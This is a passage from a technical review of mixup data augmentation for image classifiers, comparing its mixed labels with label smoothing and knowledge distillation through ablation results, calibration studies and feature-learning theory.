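A matching formula recovers the truck's output, and the loss compares each recovered output with its own hard label. The version that does this only at the last layer raised accuracy by 1.12 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.24 on CIFAR-100, but lowered it by 1.55 on SVHN. Ordinary input-only mixing penalises the network for responding to the truck in a picture labelled "car". In this method, the subtraction can cancel the truck's contribution, which may be why hard labels work so much better. The method needs two blends per pair, so it changes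 more than the labels, but it suggests that soft targets are only one way to account for the second image.

### How closely the label has to follow the picture

Even if the label has to account for both images, it might not need the exact proportions. *CutMix* (2019) tests this for its own cut-and-paste method, using a PyramidNet-200 with 27 million parameters on CIFAR-100.

| Label for the combined picture | Test error |
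|---|---|
| No pasting, hard label | 16.45% |
| No pasting, label smoothing with ε = 0.1 | 16.73% |
| Pasting, label of the larger part only | 15.89% |
| Pasting, always half and half | 15.17% |
| Pasting, labels in proportion to area | 14.47% |

Keeping only the larger part's label recovers 0.56 of the 1.98-point gain. Labelling every picture half-and-half with both classes recovers 1.28 points, even though those proportions are wrong for most pictures, and using the correct proportions adds the remaining 0.70. The errors are averaged over three runs, using each run's best result during training, so they all look a little too low. A pasted rectangle, unlike a blend, can also hide an object completely.

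Some recipes, like that of Perch 2.0, leave the mixing proportions out of the labels. *ResNet strikes back* (2021) describes an ImageNet recipe that treats every class as a separate yes-or-no question and sets the target to 1 for both classes in a mixed picture, whatever their shares. This did slightly better than the usual cross-entropy when each had its best settings. The comparison changes the loss function as well as the labels, so it shows only that a good recipe can do without the proportions, not that they are useless.

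*Data Augmentation by Pairing Samples for Images Classification* (Inoue, 2018) seems to go further and do without mixed labels. Its method, SamplePairing, averages two random images with equal weight and keeps only the first one's label. Error fell from 8.22% to 6.93% on CIFAR-10 with a small convolutional network, and from 33.5% to 29.0% on ImageNet with GoogLeNet, an older and larger network.

SamplePairing in effect mixes labels, because an equal blend of two images is equally likely to carry either image's label. The network's best prediction is therefore 50–50, which is mixup's target when λ is 1/2. Inoue also tried explicit half-and-half labels and found no significant difference, as expected from Huszár's identity. His method is therefore close to mixup with a very large α, plus a schedule that switches blending off for two epochs in every ten and again at the end of training. The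 results are good evidence that equal blends can help and that the final network benefits from some unblended images, but not evidence against label mixing.

Inoue also found that random mixing weights did worse than equal ones. This would be expected if those runs also kept the first label, because the effective target would then stay at 50–50 however uneven the blend was.

The images don't need to be blended linearly. In *Improved Mixed-Example Data Augmentation*, Summers and Dinneen (2018) tried 13 other ways of combining two images on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They nearly always weighted the two labels by each image's share of the mix, as mixup does. For each method, they averaged three ResNet-18 runs.

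| How the two images combine | CIFAR-10 error | CIFAR-100 error |
|---|---|---|
| No mixing | 5.4% | 23.6% |
| Mixup | 4.3% | 22.4% |
| Top of one image, bottom of the other | 4.4% | 21.4% |
| Random 2 × 2 grid of pieces | 4.1% | 21.4% |
| Pieces and blending together | 3.8% | 20.5% |
| Each pixel from a random image | 5.7% | 26.0% |

A grid of pieces involves no averaging of pixels, yet it did at least as well as mixup. This counts against the original explanation that mixup works by making networks behave linearly between training examples, at least as an account of the whole gain. It doesn't count against mixed labels, which all these methods share. Choosing each pixel at random (last row) uses the same distribution of λ and the same soft labels as mixup, but it made the network perform worse than no mixing at all. Summers and Dinneen suspect that the speckled pictures hide local detail.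 Labels that match a picture's proportions don't help if the network can't recognise what is in it.

Most of mixup's accuracy gain on the CIFAR benchmarks depends on combining images from different classes and training the network to account for both classes. Soft labels alone and blended images alone each give a small or unreliable part of the gain. The exact proportions help, but the CutMix test suggests that they matter less than including the second class.

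The evidence is old for such a widely used method. The only experiment that combines blended inputs with independent label smoothing used one small network on CIFAR-10 in 2017. Later tests cover deeper networks, but all are convolutional designs from the 2010s. There seems to be no accuracy ablation from 2025 or 2026 on a vision transformer or any other current architecture.

In the nearest recent test, a privacy study called *Confidently Wrong*, Zhang, Lan and colleagues (2026) trained a ResNet-152 to recognise 530 people and then attacked it to reconstruct their faces. The attack succeeded 85.9% of the time after standard training, 86.3% after label smoothing and 10.9% after mixup with α = 2.5. On blended faces, the label-smoothed network assigned a total probability of 0.44 to the two people in the blend, while the mixup network assigned them 0.71 and followed the mixing proportions most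 closely.

The paper attributes the protection to blending the inputs, but it did not test blended faces with hard labels, so the link between face and label could matter just as much. Protection also does not indicate higher accuracy here, since mixup lowered this network's accuracy from 96.4% to 94.6%.

### What mixed labels do to confidence

The case that mixing labels matters looks stronger for calibration. *On Mixup Training*, by Thulasidasan and colleagues, compared mixup with standard training, label smoothing and a direct penalty on confident predictions, using several image benchmarks, including ImageNet, and three text datasets. For text, they blended the numerical representations of words because raw text can't be averaged. They concluded that mixup generally gives better calibration than the alternatives, though in their ResNet-18 results this depends on α.

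| Training method | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 ECE | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-100 ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 95.12% | 0.023 | 78.28% | 0.049 |
| Label smoothing, ε = 0.1 | 95.51% | 0.089 | 79.08% | 0.066 |
| Mixup, α = 0.4 (CIFAR-10) or 0.5 (CIFAR-100) | 96.16% | 0.019 | 79.57% | 0.035 |
| Mixup, α = 1 | 96.04% | 0.100 | 79.54% | 0.091 |

The smaller α improved calibration a little. At α = 1, the ECE was about four times that of standard training on CIFAR-10 and nearly twice on CIFAR-100, because the network had become underconfident. Label smoothing also made the network underconfident. It greatly improved calibration in the experiment by Müller and colleagues, but their network was far more overconfident without it. Soft labels lower confidence, so whether they improve calibration depends on how confident the network would be without them.

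To separate the effect of mixing labels from that of mixing inputs, Thulasidasan and colleagues blended the images but gave each blend the hard label of the nearer class, the same step-shaped target as in the original ablation. Across several datasets and networks, this did not give the calibration benefit of full mixup. They report the comparison only in charts, so the size of the difference is hard to state. They attribute it to hard labels encouraging ever larger logits. With full mixup, the expected calibration error (ECE) stayed low even after 1,000 epochs.

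Lowering confidence can also harm calibration. *Combining Ensembles and Data Augmentation can Harm your Calibration* (2020) attributes the underconfidence of ensembles of mixup-trained networks to mixup's soft labels. Averaging the networks' predictions already lowers confidence, and the two effects add up. The paper proposes applying mixup only to the classes on which the model is overconfident.

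The evidence on unfamiliar images is contradictory. AUROC is the chance that a familiar image gets a higher confidence than an unfamiliar one, and guessing gives 50%. Thulasidasan and colleagues found that mixup raised AUROC from 80.6% to 83.3% for photographs of unseen classes. In the *CutMix* experiments, which used a different network and seven sets of unfamiliar images, mixup lowered it from 87.3% to 49.3%. Neither experiment tested the labels separately from the inputs.

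### Confidence after recalibration

Wang and colleagues compared the networks before and after fitting a temperature to each, because a network's raw confidence matters less if its users will correct it anyway. Mixup had a lower ECE than standard training in nearly 60% of their comparisons before this step, but a higher ECE in nearly 82% after it. The main exception was CIFAR-100 at α = 0.1, where the ResNet-110's recalibrated ECE was 0.014 with mixup and 0.026 with standard training.

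An ablation by Wang and colleagues suggests that the mixed labels cause the higher calibration error after recalibration. On CIFAR-100, mixing only the labels raised the recalibrated ECE by 1.6 percentage points on average, while mixing only the inputs lowered it by 0.5. On CIFAR-10, it rose by 0.8 and fell by 0.2, respectively. Wang and colleagues argue that soft labels penalise confidence and leave less room for recalibration to improve the network. *Beyond One-Hot Labels* (2025) argues instead that the images are the cause, because unrealistic blends teach a network little about confidence on real photographs. The images may contribute, but the networks trained with only mixed labels had no blended images in their training data and still had a higher recalibrated ECE than those trained with full mixup.

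Label mixing is therefore the part of mixup that affects confidence. It can help a network that won't be recalibrated after training, provided α is small enough. On clean data, fitting a temperature to a network trained with hard labels usually works better.

Theory and experiments suggest that this advice changes when classes overlap, meaning that the same input can belong to more than one class. *When and How Mixup Improves Calibration* (Linjun Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2021) proves that mixup improves calibration in certain high-dimensional statistical models. *On the Limitations of Temperature Scaling for Distributions with Overlaps* proves that temperature scaling after standard training gets worse as the overlap grows, and is no better than random with very many classes. Models trained with a modified mixup loss stay reasonably well calibrated in the same setting. Ordinary mixup also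 gave much better calibration than standard training on image benchmarks with deliberately corrupted labels, where hard targets are often wrong.

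## Whether mixup's targets act like a teacher's

Mixed labels might also help in the way distillation does, by giving the network targets that resemble a teacher's predictions. But label smoothing is formally a special case of distillation, so any resemblance between mixup and label smoothing can also look like a resemblance to distillation.

### Label smoothing as distillation from a uniform teacher

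At a temperature of 1, the distillation loss adds two cross-entropies for the same student output p, one with the hard target y and one with the teacher's output p_t. Cross-entropy is linear in the target, so the two terms merge:

(1 − β) H(y, p) + β H(p_t, p) = H((1 − β)y + βp_t, p)

The student therefore trains on a single soft target, a weighted average of the hard target and the teacher's output. If the teacher gives every class a probability of 1/K for every image, this average is the label smoothing target with ε = β. Yuan, Tay and colleagues (2019), in *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation via Label Smoothing Regularization*, pointed out this link and concluded that distillation is label smoothing with a learned distribution.

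Suppose a teacher assigns a photograph of a car probabilities of 0.67 for car, 0.24 for garbage truck and 0.09 for carrot. With β = 0.3, the student's target is 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03. Label smoothing with ε = 0.15 gives 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05. The two targets differ only in how they divide the remaining 0.10 between truck and carrot.

To find out how much a teacher's knowledge matters, Yuan and colleagues tried some very poor teachers. One was a ResNet-18 trained for one epoch, which classified only 15.5% of CIFAR-100 test images correctly. They also replaced the network with a rule that gives the correct class a probability of 0.99 and divides the rest equally among the other classes. The table shows the test accuracy of two small students.

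| Source of soft targets | MobileNetV2 | ShuffleNetV2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.4% | 70.3% |
| Label smoothing | 69.3% | 70.8% |
| ResNet-18 after one epoch | 70.7% | 71.8% |
| Hand-made rule | 70.9% | 72.1% |
| Fully trained ResNet-18 | 71.1% | 72.1% |

The one-epoch teacher's outputs may still have contained some information about which classes look alike, since its 15.5% accuracy is far above the 1% expected from guessing. The hand-made rule contains no such information, yet it did about as well as the fully trained teacher. Information about class similarity therefore seems to have added little for these two students.

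But the rule also did much better than label smoothing, which equally ignores class similarity. A likely reason is that, with the rule, Yuan and colleagues divided both the teacher's and the student's logits by a temperature of 20 or more. The two loss terms then contain different student outputs and no longer merge into one. At a temperature of 20, the rule's target is almost uniform, with 0.016 on the correct class and 0.010 on each of the others. But the student matches it only when its correct logit exceeds the others by log 9,801, or about 9.2, whereas a uniform target pushes that difference towards zero. A nearly uniform target at high temperature can therefore have a very different effect from label smoothing. This weakens Yuan and colleagues' argument that a higher temperature brings the two methods closer. They also tuned the temperature and weight for each network, which may account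 for some of the rule's advantage.

### Smoothing that differs between examples

Zhang and Sabuncu (2020), in *Self-Distillation as Instance-Specific Label Smoothing*, make a narrower claim about self-distillation, in which the teacher has the same architecture as the student and so isn't a bigger or better model. They treat the soft target as a prior belief about an image's class probabilities, which training combines with the observed label. Label smoothing uses the same prior for every image, but self-distillation takes it from the teacher's output, so a typical cat gets little smoothing and an ambiguous one gets more.

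To test whether this variation matters, they kept the average amount of smoothing equal. Label smoothing used ε = 0.15, and they chose the teacher's temperature so that the average target on the true class was also about 0.85. Self-distillation was more accurate in every comparison, with ResNet and DenseNet networks on CIFAR-100, Tiny-ImageNet and a set of bird photographs. (They applied the temperature only to the teacher, so here the two loss terms do merge, and a very high temperature really does reduce distillation to label smoothing.)

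Self-distillation helped less with more training data and with heavier weight decay, as one would expect of a regulariser. Mixup also helped less with heavier weight decay in the 2017 ablation. But most regularisers help less when another is made stronger, so the shared pattern is little evidence that mixup works like distillation.

### Confidence after distillation and after smoothing

Sultan (2023), in *Knowledge Distillation ≈ Label Smoothing*, rejects the equivalence between distillation and label smoothing because they usually change a model's confidence in opposite directions. Label smoothing always pulls predictions towards a uniform distribution, but distillation makes a student more confident when the teacher is more confident than the student would have been alone.

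Sultan tested this on four text classification tasks with DistilBERT, a small language model, as the student and the larger BERT as the teacher. On a paraphrase recognition task, the average entropy of the predictions was 0.112 after standard training, 0.690 after label smoothing and 0.055 after distillation. Distillation lowered the entropy on all four tasks and raised accuracy by 0.5 to 1.0 points. When DistilBERT was the teacher and BERT the student, entropy rose on three tasks, though far less than with label smoothing, so the student's confidence seems to follow the teacher's.

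Each model was trained only once, so the small differences in accuracy are unreliable, but the differences in entropy are large. These results don't contradict Zhang and Sabuncu, because Sultan objects to equating distillation with uniform smoothing. Sultan calls per-example smoothing a fundamentally different claim because the network that sets how much to smooth each example supplies new information about the task.

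Useful teacher labels need not be especially soft, either. In a mathematical model of self-distillation with noisy labels, *The Effect of Optimal Self-Distillation in Noisy Gaussian Mixture Model* (2025) finds that the best labels for the student are more extreme than the teacher's probabilities.

By Sultan's test, mixup is closer to label smoothing than to ordinary distillation. Mixup made LeNet less confident than label smoothing did, and the networks that Thulasidasan and colleagues trained with mixup at α = 1 were clearly underconfident.

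### What mixup's teacher would be

A teacher takes an input and returns class probabilities. If mixup is a form of distillation, some function of the blended image must return mixup's targets.

The obvious candidate for a teacher returns λy₁ + (1 − λ)y₂, but computing this requires knowing which two images were blended, and the blend alone may not reveal them. In the earlier three-point example, the even blend of points 0 and 2 lands on point 1 but has a different label from point 1, and no function of the position can return both labels. *Global Mixup* (2022) describes the same problem for nearly identical blends that get opposite labels because they come from different pairs.

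Such collisions are much rarer with photographs. In principle, someone could find the target for a given blend by searching the training set for the two images that produce it, which would make the target a function of the input. But this function is only a lookup table that returns the hard label for an unblended training photograph and nothing for a new one, while a teacher network gives probabilities for any photograph.

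The conditional mixup target q*, the average target of all the virtual samples that land on an input, avoids the contradiction. It even turns mixup into distillation exactly, with a temperature of 1 and all the weight on the teacher:

E [ H(ỹ, p(x̃)) ] = E [ H(q*(x̃), p(x̃)) ]

This equation proves very little, because the same algebra turns standard training into distillation from the average label at each input, so it can't explain why mixup or standard training works better than the other. The teacher q* is also just a weighted average of training labels, not the output of a trained network. For photographs, nearly every blend comes from only one pair, because line segments between randomly placed points almost never cross in three or more dimensions. In that case q* is that pair's mixed label, with no averaging across pairs. Where segments do meet, averaging can produce a bad teacher.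 At point 1 in the three-point example, it gives the wrong class most of the probability.

A real network can't distinguish all the blends that lie close together, so it averages over them. Its predictions may then reflect which images look alike, but that information comes from the images and how the network represents them, not from mixup's labels.

### Targets that lower the variance

We can also test the resemblance by asking why distillation helps and whether the same reason applies to mixup. *A Statistical Perspective on Distillation* (Menon, Rawat and colleagues, 2021) starts its explanation from a perfect teacher, which outputs the true class probabilities p*(x), the share of each class among all inputs identical to x. An observed label is a single random draw from those probabilities.

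Suppose a blurry photograph has a 70% chance of showing a cat and a 30% chance of showing a dog, and the model gives cat 0.6. The loss is 0.51 if the label happens to be "cat" and 0.92 if it is "dog". With the true probabilities as the target, the loss is always 0.63, the average of the two. Both kinds of target give the right loss on average, but the hard one adds noise. In general, for a fixed model,

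Var(loss with hard labels) = Var(loss with true probabilities) + E_x [ Var(loss | x) ]

where the last term is the noise from drawing labels. It disappears with the perfect teacher, so the average loss over a limited training set is a more reliable guide to the loss on new data.

Real teachers only estimate p*. For a model that trains on N examples with a teacher p_t, Menon and colleagues prove a bound of the form

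E [ (distillation loss − true loss)² ] ≤ (1/N) · Var(p_t · ℓ) + C · (E‖p_t − p*‖)²

where ℓ lists the loss for each possible class and C is a constant. More examples shrink the variance term but not the teacher's error. By this account label smoothing is a compromise, a target that is slightly wrong but less variable.

The theory predicts that a teacher's probabilities matter more than its accuracy. On artificial data, Menon and colleagues distorted a teacher's probabilities without changing which class ranked highest, and the students got worse. On CIFAR-100, they trained ResNet teachers with 8 to 56 layers. Deeper teachers were more accurate, but beyond 14 layers their probabilities got worse, and the 14-layer teacher produced the best 8-layer student. *SGD-Based Knowledge Distillation with Bayesian Teachers* (2026) also finds that training varies less and accuracy is higher when the teacher's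 probabilities are closer to the true ones. But *Knowledge Distillation Based on Transformed Teacher Matching* (2024) objects that the variance result does not explain why minimising such a loss should improve the student's accuracy.

Newer theory suggests that the benefit may be speed. Xie, Schmidt and Duchi (2026), in *Two Mathematical Models of Knowledge Distillation*, study generalised linear models whose student sees only some of the teacher's input variables. For logistic regression, the noise in each gradient step depends on the squared difference between the prediction p and the label y, which splits into two parts:

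E [ (p − y)² | x ] = (p − p*)² + p*(1 − p*)

For the blurry photograph, the parts are 0.01 and 0.21. A perfect teacher removes the 0.21, which makes training much less noisy, but both procedures reach the same solution.

The same holds for a teacher trained on the same finite dataset as the student. At the teacher's optimum, its errors sum to zero when weighted by any of its input variables, including those the student uses, so replacing the labels with the teacher's outputs doesn't change the equations for the student's solution. In this model, a teacher can't improve the final student by reprocessing the student's own training labels. Menon and colleagues' perfect teacher helps because its outputs contain information that those labels don't.

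Mixup adds no such knowledge to its targets. They combine two observed labels, so if someone has labelled a dog "cat", every blend containing that photograph repeats the mistake in proportion to the photograph's share. Mixup also changes the solution in most classifiers, rather than only speeding up the search for it. Lower label variance therefore doesn't explain why mixup beats standard training.

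The teacher explanation fits the comparison between mixup and its hard-label version. The mixed label is the average of the random hard labels, so using it removes the noise of drawing labels at random, as the perfect teacher does. Shimada and colleagues' network made fewer errors on CIFAR-100 with mixed labels. But Xie and colleagues' theorems for simple models predict only a faster approach to the same solution. A remaining gap after 200 epochs suggests either that training was too short or that noise affects which solution a deep network finds.

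### Similar classes and difficult examples

The most familiar explanation of distillation is that the teacher's small probabilities show which classes resemble each other. Mixup with random pairing can't convey this, because it is as likely to blend a cat with a truck as with a dog.

Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2021), in *Similarity Transfer for Knowledge Distillation*, nevertheless argue that mixed labels contribute information about similarity. They correctly point out that a cat is more likely to be mistaken for a dog than for a car, but mixup's labels don't reflect this. Their method also trains the student on a real teacher's outputs for the blended images, and those outputs can contain similarity information, so the benefit of the method as a whole isn't evidence that the mixed labels contain any.

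Distillation may also help by weighting examples by their difficulty. Fang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation*, include this in their summary of why distillation works. A training step pushes the correct logit up in proportion to the target minus the current probability. Suppose a student gives the correct class 0.5 on two photographs. With hard targets, both pushes are 0.5. If the teacher gives one photograph 0.95 and the other 0.6, the pushes are 0.45 and 0.10, so the student learns mostly from the clearer photograph.

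Mixup's targets vary too, which is why Zhang and Sabuncu suggest that mixup might belong with distillation as a source of varied labels. But this variation does not depend on how hard an image is to classify, so a blurry photo of a cat and a clear one have the same average target for any value of α.

They tested a method called Beta smoothing, which draws a different amount of smoothing for each image in a batch and gives the largest amounts to the images the network is least confident about. It spreads the smoothed probability evenly over the wrong classes, so its targets contain no information about which classes are similar. Beta smoothing beat ordinary label smoothing in all but one of the main comparisons. When they assigned the same random amounts without regard to confidence, accuracy and calibration were generally worse, and they concluded that varying the amount of smoothing alone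 brings no significant improvement.

Mixup's labels, used without the blended images, are closer to the random version. In Wang and colleagues' ablation, using these labels with unblended images raised accuracy on CIFAR-100 but lowered it on CIFAR-10, SVHN and Tiny-ImageNet. In full mixup, the label's softness matches the strength of the second image in the blend. It therefore gives information about the blend rather than about the example, as a teacher's varying confidence does.

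### Whether better targets add anything

There is some evidence that replacing mixup's labels with more informative ones can make a large difference, which suggests that mixup's labels don't already do what a teacher's would. The first evidence comes from artificial data where the right label for a blend is known.

Suppose two equally common classes have Gaussian inputs centred at 1 and −1, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. A blend of 70% of a point at 1 and 30% of a point at −1 is at 0.4. Mixup's label there gives 0.7 to the class centred at 1, but an input at 0.4 belongs to that class with a probability of about 0.96. Mixup's label changes linearly between the two points, whereas the true probability follows an S-shaped logistic curve, so mixup is a biased teacher here by Menon and colleagues' standard.

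*GenLabel* (2022) compares the two kinds of label on a toy dataset. Mixup produced a much smaller margin between the decision boundary and the data than standard training when the blends had straight-line labels, but a larger margin than standard training when they had logistic labels. The paper therefore relabels the blends using generative models, which learn how the data are distributed. *Global Mixup* also relabels blends, using more than the two source images. The right label is less clear for blended photographs than for toy data.

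*SMILE* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2021) offers a test on real images, although it adds a teacher's targets to mixup's labels rather than replacing them. The teacher is a recent copy of the network in training, which starts from a model pretrained on ImageNet. The teacher processes the two original photographs separately. *SMILE* then mixes the teacher's features, the 2,048 numbers just before the final layer, in the proportion λ, and trains the student to produce the mixed features from the blended photograph. It does the same with the teacher's outputs for the 1,000 ImageNet classes.

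On photographs of 200 bird species, a pretrained ResNet-50 reached these accuracies:

| Fine-tuning method | 30% of the training images | All training images |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 65.5% | 79.9% |
| Mixup labels | 65.8% | 80.8% |
| Mixup labels plus a teacher's features for the blend | 66.1% | 81.1% |
| Mixed ImageNet-class outputs | 66.5% | 81.6% |
| Mixed features | 69.3% | 82.1% |
| SMILE, all targets together | 69.5% | 82.5% |

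The mixed class outputs are the closest to a teacher's soft labels, and they did slightly better than mixup's own labels. Most of the improvement came from the features, which describe an image in far more detail than class probabilities. Richer targets therefore help, but the experiment gives less evidence about whether better class probabilities would.

It also matters whether the teacher's features come from the blended photograph or from the two originals. Using a fixed pretrained teacher's features on the blend, as in the third row, added only about 0.3 points to mixup. SMILE, which mixes the teacher's features from the two originals, still reached 68.7% with a fixed pretrained teacher and 30% of the images. The two methods differ in other details, but a teacher's features on a blend may be a poor target when, as Medina and colleagues point out, the teacher has never trained on blends.

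Li and colleagues also measured how far the network's output on a blend departed from a straight line between its outputs on either side, with lower scores meaning a straighter line. Standard fine-tuning scored 1.91 on training images and 1.86 on test images. Mixup improved the training score to 1.65 but worsened the test score to 2.00, while SMILE improved both, to 1.82 and 1.75. Trained on only 30% of a small dataset, the mixup network seems to have learned the labels for its training pairs without learning a rule that carried over to new birds.

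## Which features mixup, label smoothing and distillation make a model learn

Mixup's targets contain no information from a teacher, but a network trained on them could still learn the same features as a distilled student. A feature here is a pattern that helps to identify a class, such as the wheels or headlights of a car. Several theorems describe which features a network learns, so the two networks can be compared.

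### How a student learns what its labels leave out

In *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2020) trained ten ResNet-34 networks on CIFAR-100 that differed only in their random seeds. On average, each network classified 71.7% of the test images correctly, but an ensemble that averaged the ten networks' outputs got 76.9%. A new network of the same size as one member reached 73.7% when the ensemble was its teacher, and 73.1% when the teacher was another single network. So a single ResNet-34 can be more accurate than standard training makes it. Training the ten networks together as one large model gave only 68.9%, so size doesn't explain the ensemble's lead.

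Their explanation is that most images offer several ways to recognise the class. Suppose either wheels or headlights are enough to identify a car. In 80% of car photographs both are visible, 10% show only the wheels and 10% only the headlights. Because a network starts with random weights, it responds slightly more to one of the two, say the wheels, and training amplifies the lead. Once it recognises wheels, it classifies 90% of the training cars with high confidence, and those photographs produce almost no gradient. The remaining photographs are too few to teach it about headlights, so it memorises their random details instead. It reaches perfect training accuracy but recognises only 90% of new cars. Another network may happen to learn headlights instead, which is why averaging the predictions of several networks helps.

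The student learns the missing feature from the ensemble's small probabilities. For example, a cat's eyes in a photograph may look a little like headlights. An ensemble that has learned both car features, wheels and headlights, gives "car" a small probability for this image, while a network that has learned only wheels gives it almost none. To match the ensemble, the student has to learn headlights, even if it already classifies every training image correctly.

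Allen-Zhu and Li prove this for a large number of classes k, with two features per class. Each image consists of k² patches, and all the feature vectors are orthogonal. In a small fraction μ of the images, only one of the class's two features appears at full strength. The network has two layers, and its response to a weak signal z grows like z⁴. The gradient therefore grows like z³, so a feature with a 10% stronger signal gets a gradient about 33% larger. All the models below classify every training image correctly.

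| Model | Test error |
|---|---|
| One network, standard training | between 0.49μ and 0.51μ |
| Ensemble | at most 0.001μ |
| Student of the ensemble | at most 0.001μ |
| Student of one other network | at most 0.26μ |

The last row describes self-distillation. The teacher and student each pick up one random feature per class, so together they cover three quarters of the features on average, and the student misses only a quarter of the single-feature images.

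Experiments on real networks give this account some support. Allen-Zhu and Li kept only an eighth of the channels in an intermediate layer of a ResNet and trained new networks on those channels. On CIFAR-100, the accuracy of single networks fell from 76.1% to 70.8%, while their ensemble's accuracy fell only from 80.3% to 78.8%. An ensemble should lose less accuracy if different channels contain features that can replace one another.

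Pham, Cho and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Self-Distillation*, tested the theory by repeating self-distillation, with each student teaching the next. If every student added features of its own, accuracy should keep rising, but by less each time, because the share of missing features would halve each round. In one series on CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 went from 95.57% to 95.80% in the first round, then to 95.58% and 95.62%. Under the theory, the second gain should have been about 0.1 points, which is no more than the typical variation between runs. With stronger data augmentation, the same network improved in every round, from 97.15% to 97.44%. The results therefore weaken the theory but don't refute it.

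Pham and colleagues prefer to explain self-distillation by flatter minima, where small changes to the weights barely raise the loss. Their results on SVHN don't fit this explanation well, because the first student was more accurate than its teacher but its minimum was sharper by both measures they used.

### Why even blends reward learning both features

*Provably Learning Diverse Features in Multi-View Data with Midpoint Mixup* (Chidambaram, Wang and colleagues, 2022) adapts Allen-Zhu and Li's model to midpoint mixup, in which λ is always 1/2. Mixup approaches this case as α grows.

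In their simplest version, a car image is βv₁ + (1 − β)v₂, where v₁ stands for wheels, v₂ for headlights and β is a random number between 0.1 and 0.9. One feature is therefore faint whenever the other is strong. Let a and b be the strengths with which a linear model responds to the two features:

car logit = βa + (1 − β)b

Standard training can produce a model that doesn't use the headlights. When b = 0, the logit is still at least 0.1a, so the model classifies every car with near certainty if a is large enough.

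Midpoint mixup rules this out, because a blend of a car and a truck has a half-and-half target, so the two logits must be equal. Suppose both classes have a = 10 and b = 0, and β is 0.9 in the car image and 0.2 in the truck image. The blend's logits are then 4.5 and 1, so the model gives "car" a probability of 0.97. Its loss is 1.78, compared with a minimum of 0.69, and a larger a increases the loss. With a = b = 10, both logits are 5 whatever β is, and the prediction is exactly half and half. Chidambaram and colleagues prove that, with enough data, a linear model can approach the minimum loss only if it responds equally to all the features. This argument depends on the soft target, because the uneven model would fit the blend well if it had the hard label "car".

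Their main theorems are about the two-layer network. A feature counts as learned if the network can classify an image from that feature alone. With standard training, the network learns exactly one feature for nearly every class, while with midpoint mixup it learns both features for every class. In the proofs, the weaker feature's gradient fades under standard training once the stronger feature fits the data. Under midpoint mixup, any gap between the network's responses to the two features makes its output wrong for some blends, so the weaker feature keeps receiving a gradient until the gap closes.

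These theorems do not show that mixup lowers test error. Every image in this data model contains both features, so learning one is enough for perfect accuracy on new images of the same kind. Learning the second helps only if the first is missing at test time.

Chidambaram and colleagues created that situation with real images. They attached a second image to each training image as extra colour channels. The second image came from a different class, which was always the same for a given label. They multiplied the original image by a random γ between 0 and 1 and the attached one by 1 − γ. They left the extra channels blank in the test set, so a network that relied on the attached image would lack the information it needed. The table shows the test error of a ResNet-18, averaged over five runs.

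| Training method | Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 16.6% | 27.8% | 69.3% |
| Midpoint mixup | 14.8% | 22.3% | 53.6% |
| Mixup, α = 1 | 9.7% | 18.5% | 53.4% |

Mixup helped most on CIFAR-100, which fits a theory about large numbers of classes. But the best results came from ordinary mixup, to which the theorems don't apply. In ordinary mixup λ varies, so the targets do too, and Chidambaram and colleagues prove that the linear model with equal responses then no longer reaches the minimum loss. They still expect mixup to teach the features almost equally.

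### How blending teaches rare features

Zou, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *The Benefits of Mixup for Feature Learning*, reach a similar conclusion with an argument that depends much less on the labels. They first tested whether the labels have to be mixed in the same proportions as the images. On CIFAR-10 they blended images with a λ between 0.5 and 1 but weighted the labels differently, for example by 1.5 − λ or by an independent random number. The results were comparable to mixup's or better. Unlike the independently smoothed labels in the 2017 ablation, these labels always include both classes, so the result is consistent with the CutMix test, in which the exact proportions mattered less.

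The theory concerns common and rare features, such as brown and black coats in a dataset where most cows are brown. It assumes that there are two classes and that each image consists of patches. One patch contains the class's common feature or, with a small probability ρ, its rare feature. A few patches contain faint traces of the common features of either class, and the rest are random noise.

Standard training learns the common feature first. It can then fit the images with the rare feature either by learning that feature or by memorising each image's noise. Each training step multiplies the response to the rare feature by about 1 + ηρ and the response to an image's own noise by about 1 + η/√n, where η is the learning rate and n the number of images. In the model, ρ is of order n^(−3/4). With 10,000 images, and leaving out constants and logarithms, ρ is 0.001 and 1/√n is 0.01, so the network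 memorises the noise long before it learns the rare feature. The memorised noise doesn't occur in new images, so the prediction for a new black cow depends on the faint traces and is wrong about half the time. Zou and colleagues prove that the test error stays above ρ/2.01.

With mixup at a fixed λ between 0.5 and 1, the test error gets close to zero at some point during training. The reason is that blending can put the common and the rare feature in the same patch. This network squares the response of each filter w to each patch x, so the update to w is proportional to (w·x)x. Take a filter that has learned the common feature v, with w·v = 1, but not the rare feature v′, with w·v′ = 0. A patch that contains only v′ doesn't change the filter at all. If a blend produces the patch 0.7v + 0.3v′, the update is proportional to

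0.7 (0.7v + 0.3v′) = 0.49v + 0.21v′

so the filter gains some of the rare feature because it already had the common one.

In the early phase that the proof covers, this help comes from pairs of the same class, whose target is hard. Pairs from different classes contribute almost nothing, because the 70–30 and 30–70 blends of the same two images push in opposite directions and cancel out. Blending only within classes should therefore also teach the rare feature. But within-class blends didn't beat standard training in the 2017 ablation on CIFAR-10, and they lowered average accuracy in Wang and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-100. So this mechanism probably explains little of mixup's gain on those benchmarks, although it may matter more in datasets where rare variants are a larger problem.

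The theory also implies that most of the benefit comes early in training, since later standard training doesn't erase the rare feature. Zou and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 without weight decay, cropping or flipping, and it did substantially better when they switched mixup off five-eighths of the way through than when they used it throughout. With cropping, flipping and weight decay, switching it off three-quarters of the way through helped all four networks they tried, the two simpler ones most. Liu and colleagues also found that a well-timed switch helped, but they attributed this to avoiding the harm that wrong labels do late in training. Both explanations may be right, and neither set of experiments distinguishes between them.

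### How close this comes to distillation

In these models, a distilled student and a mixup-trained network both learn features that standard training misses, but they do so in different ways. Distillation needs a teacher that has already learned the missing feature, and the student learns it from the teacher's outputs on ordinary images that contain faint traces of it. Midpoint mixup gives every car-truck pair the same half-and-half target. The network learns the second feature only because the two features vary together, so it needs both to keep its output steady. In the model of Zou and colleagues, the network learns the missing feature from the blended image.

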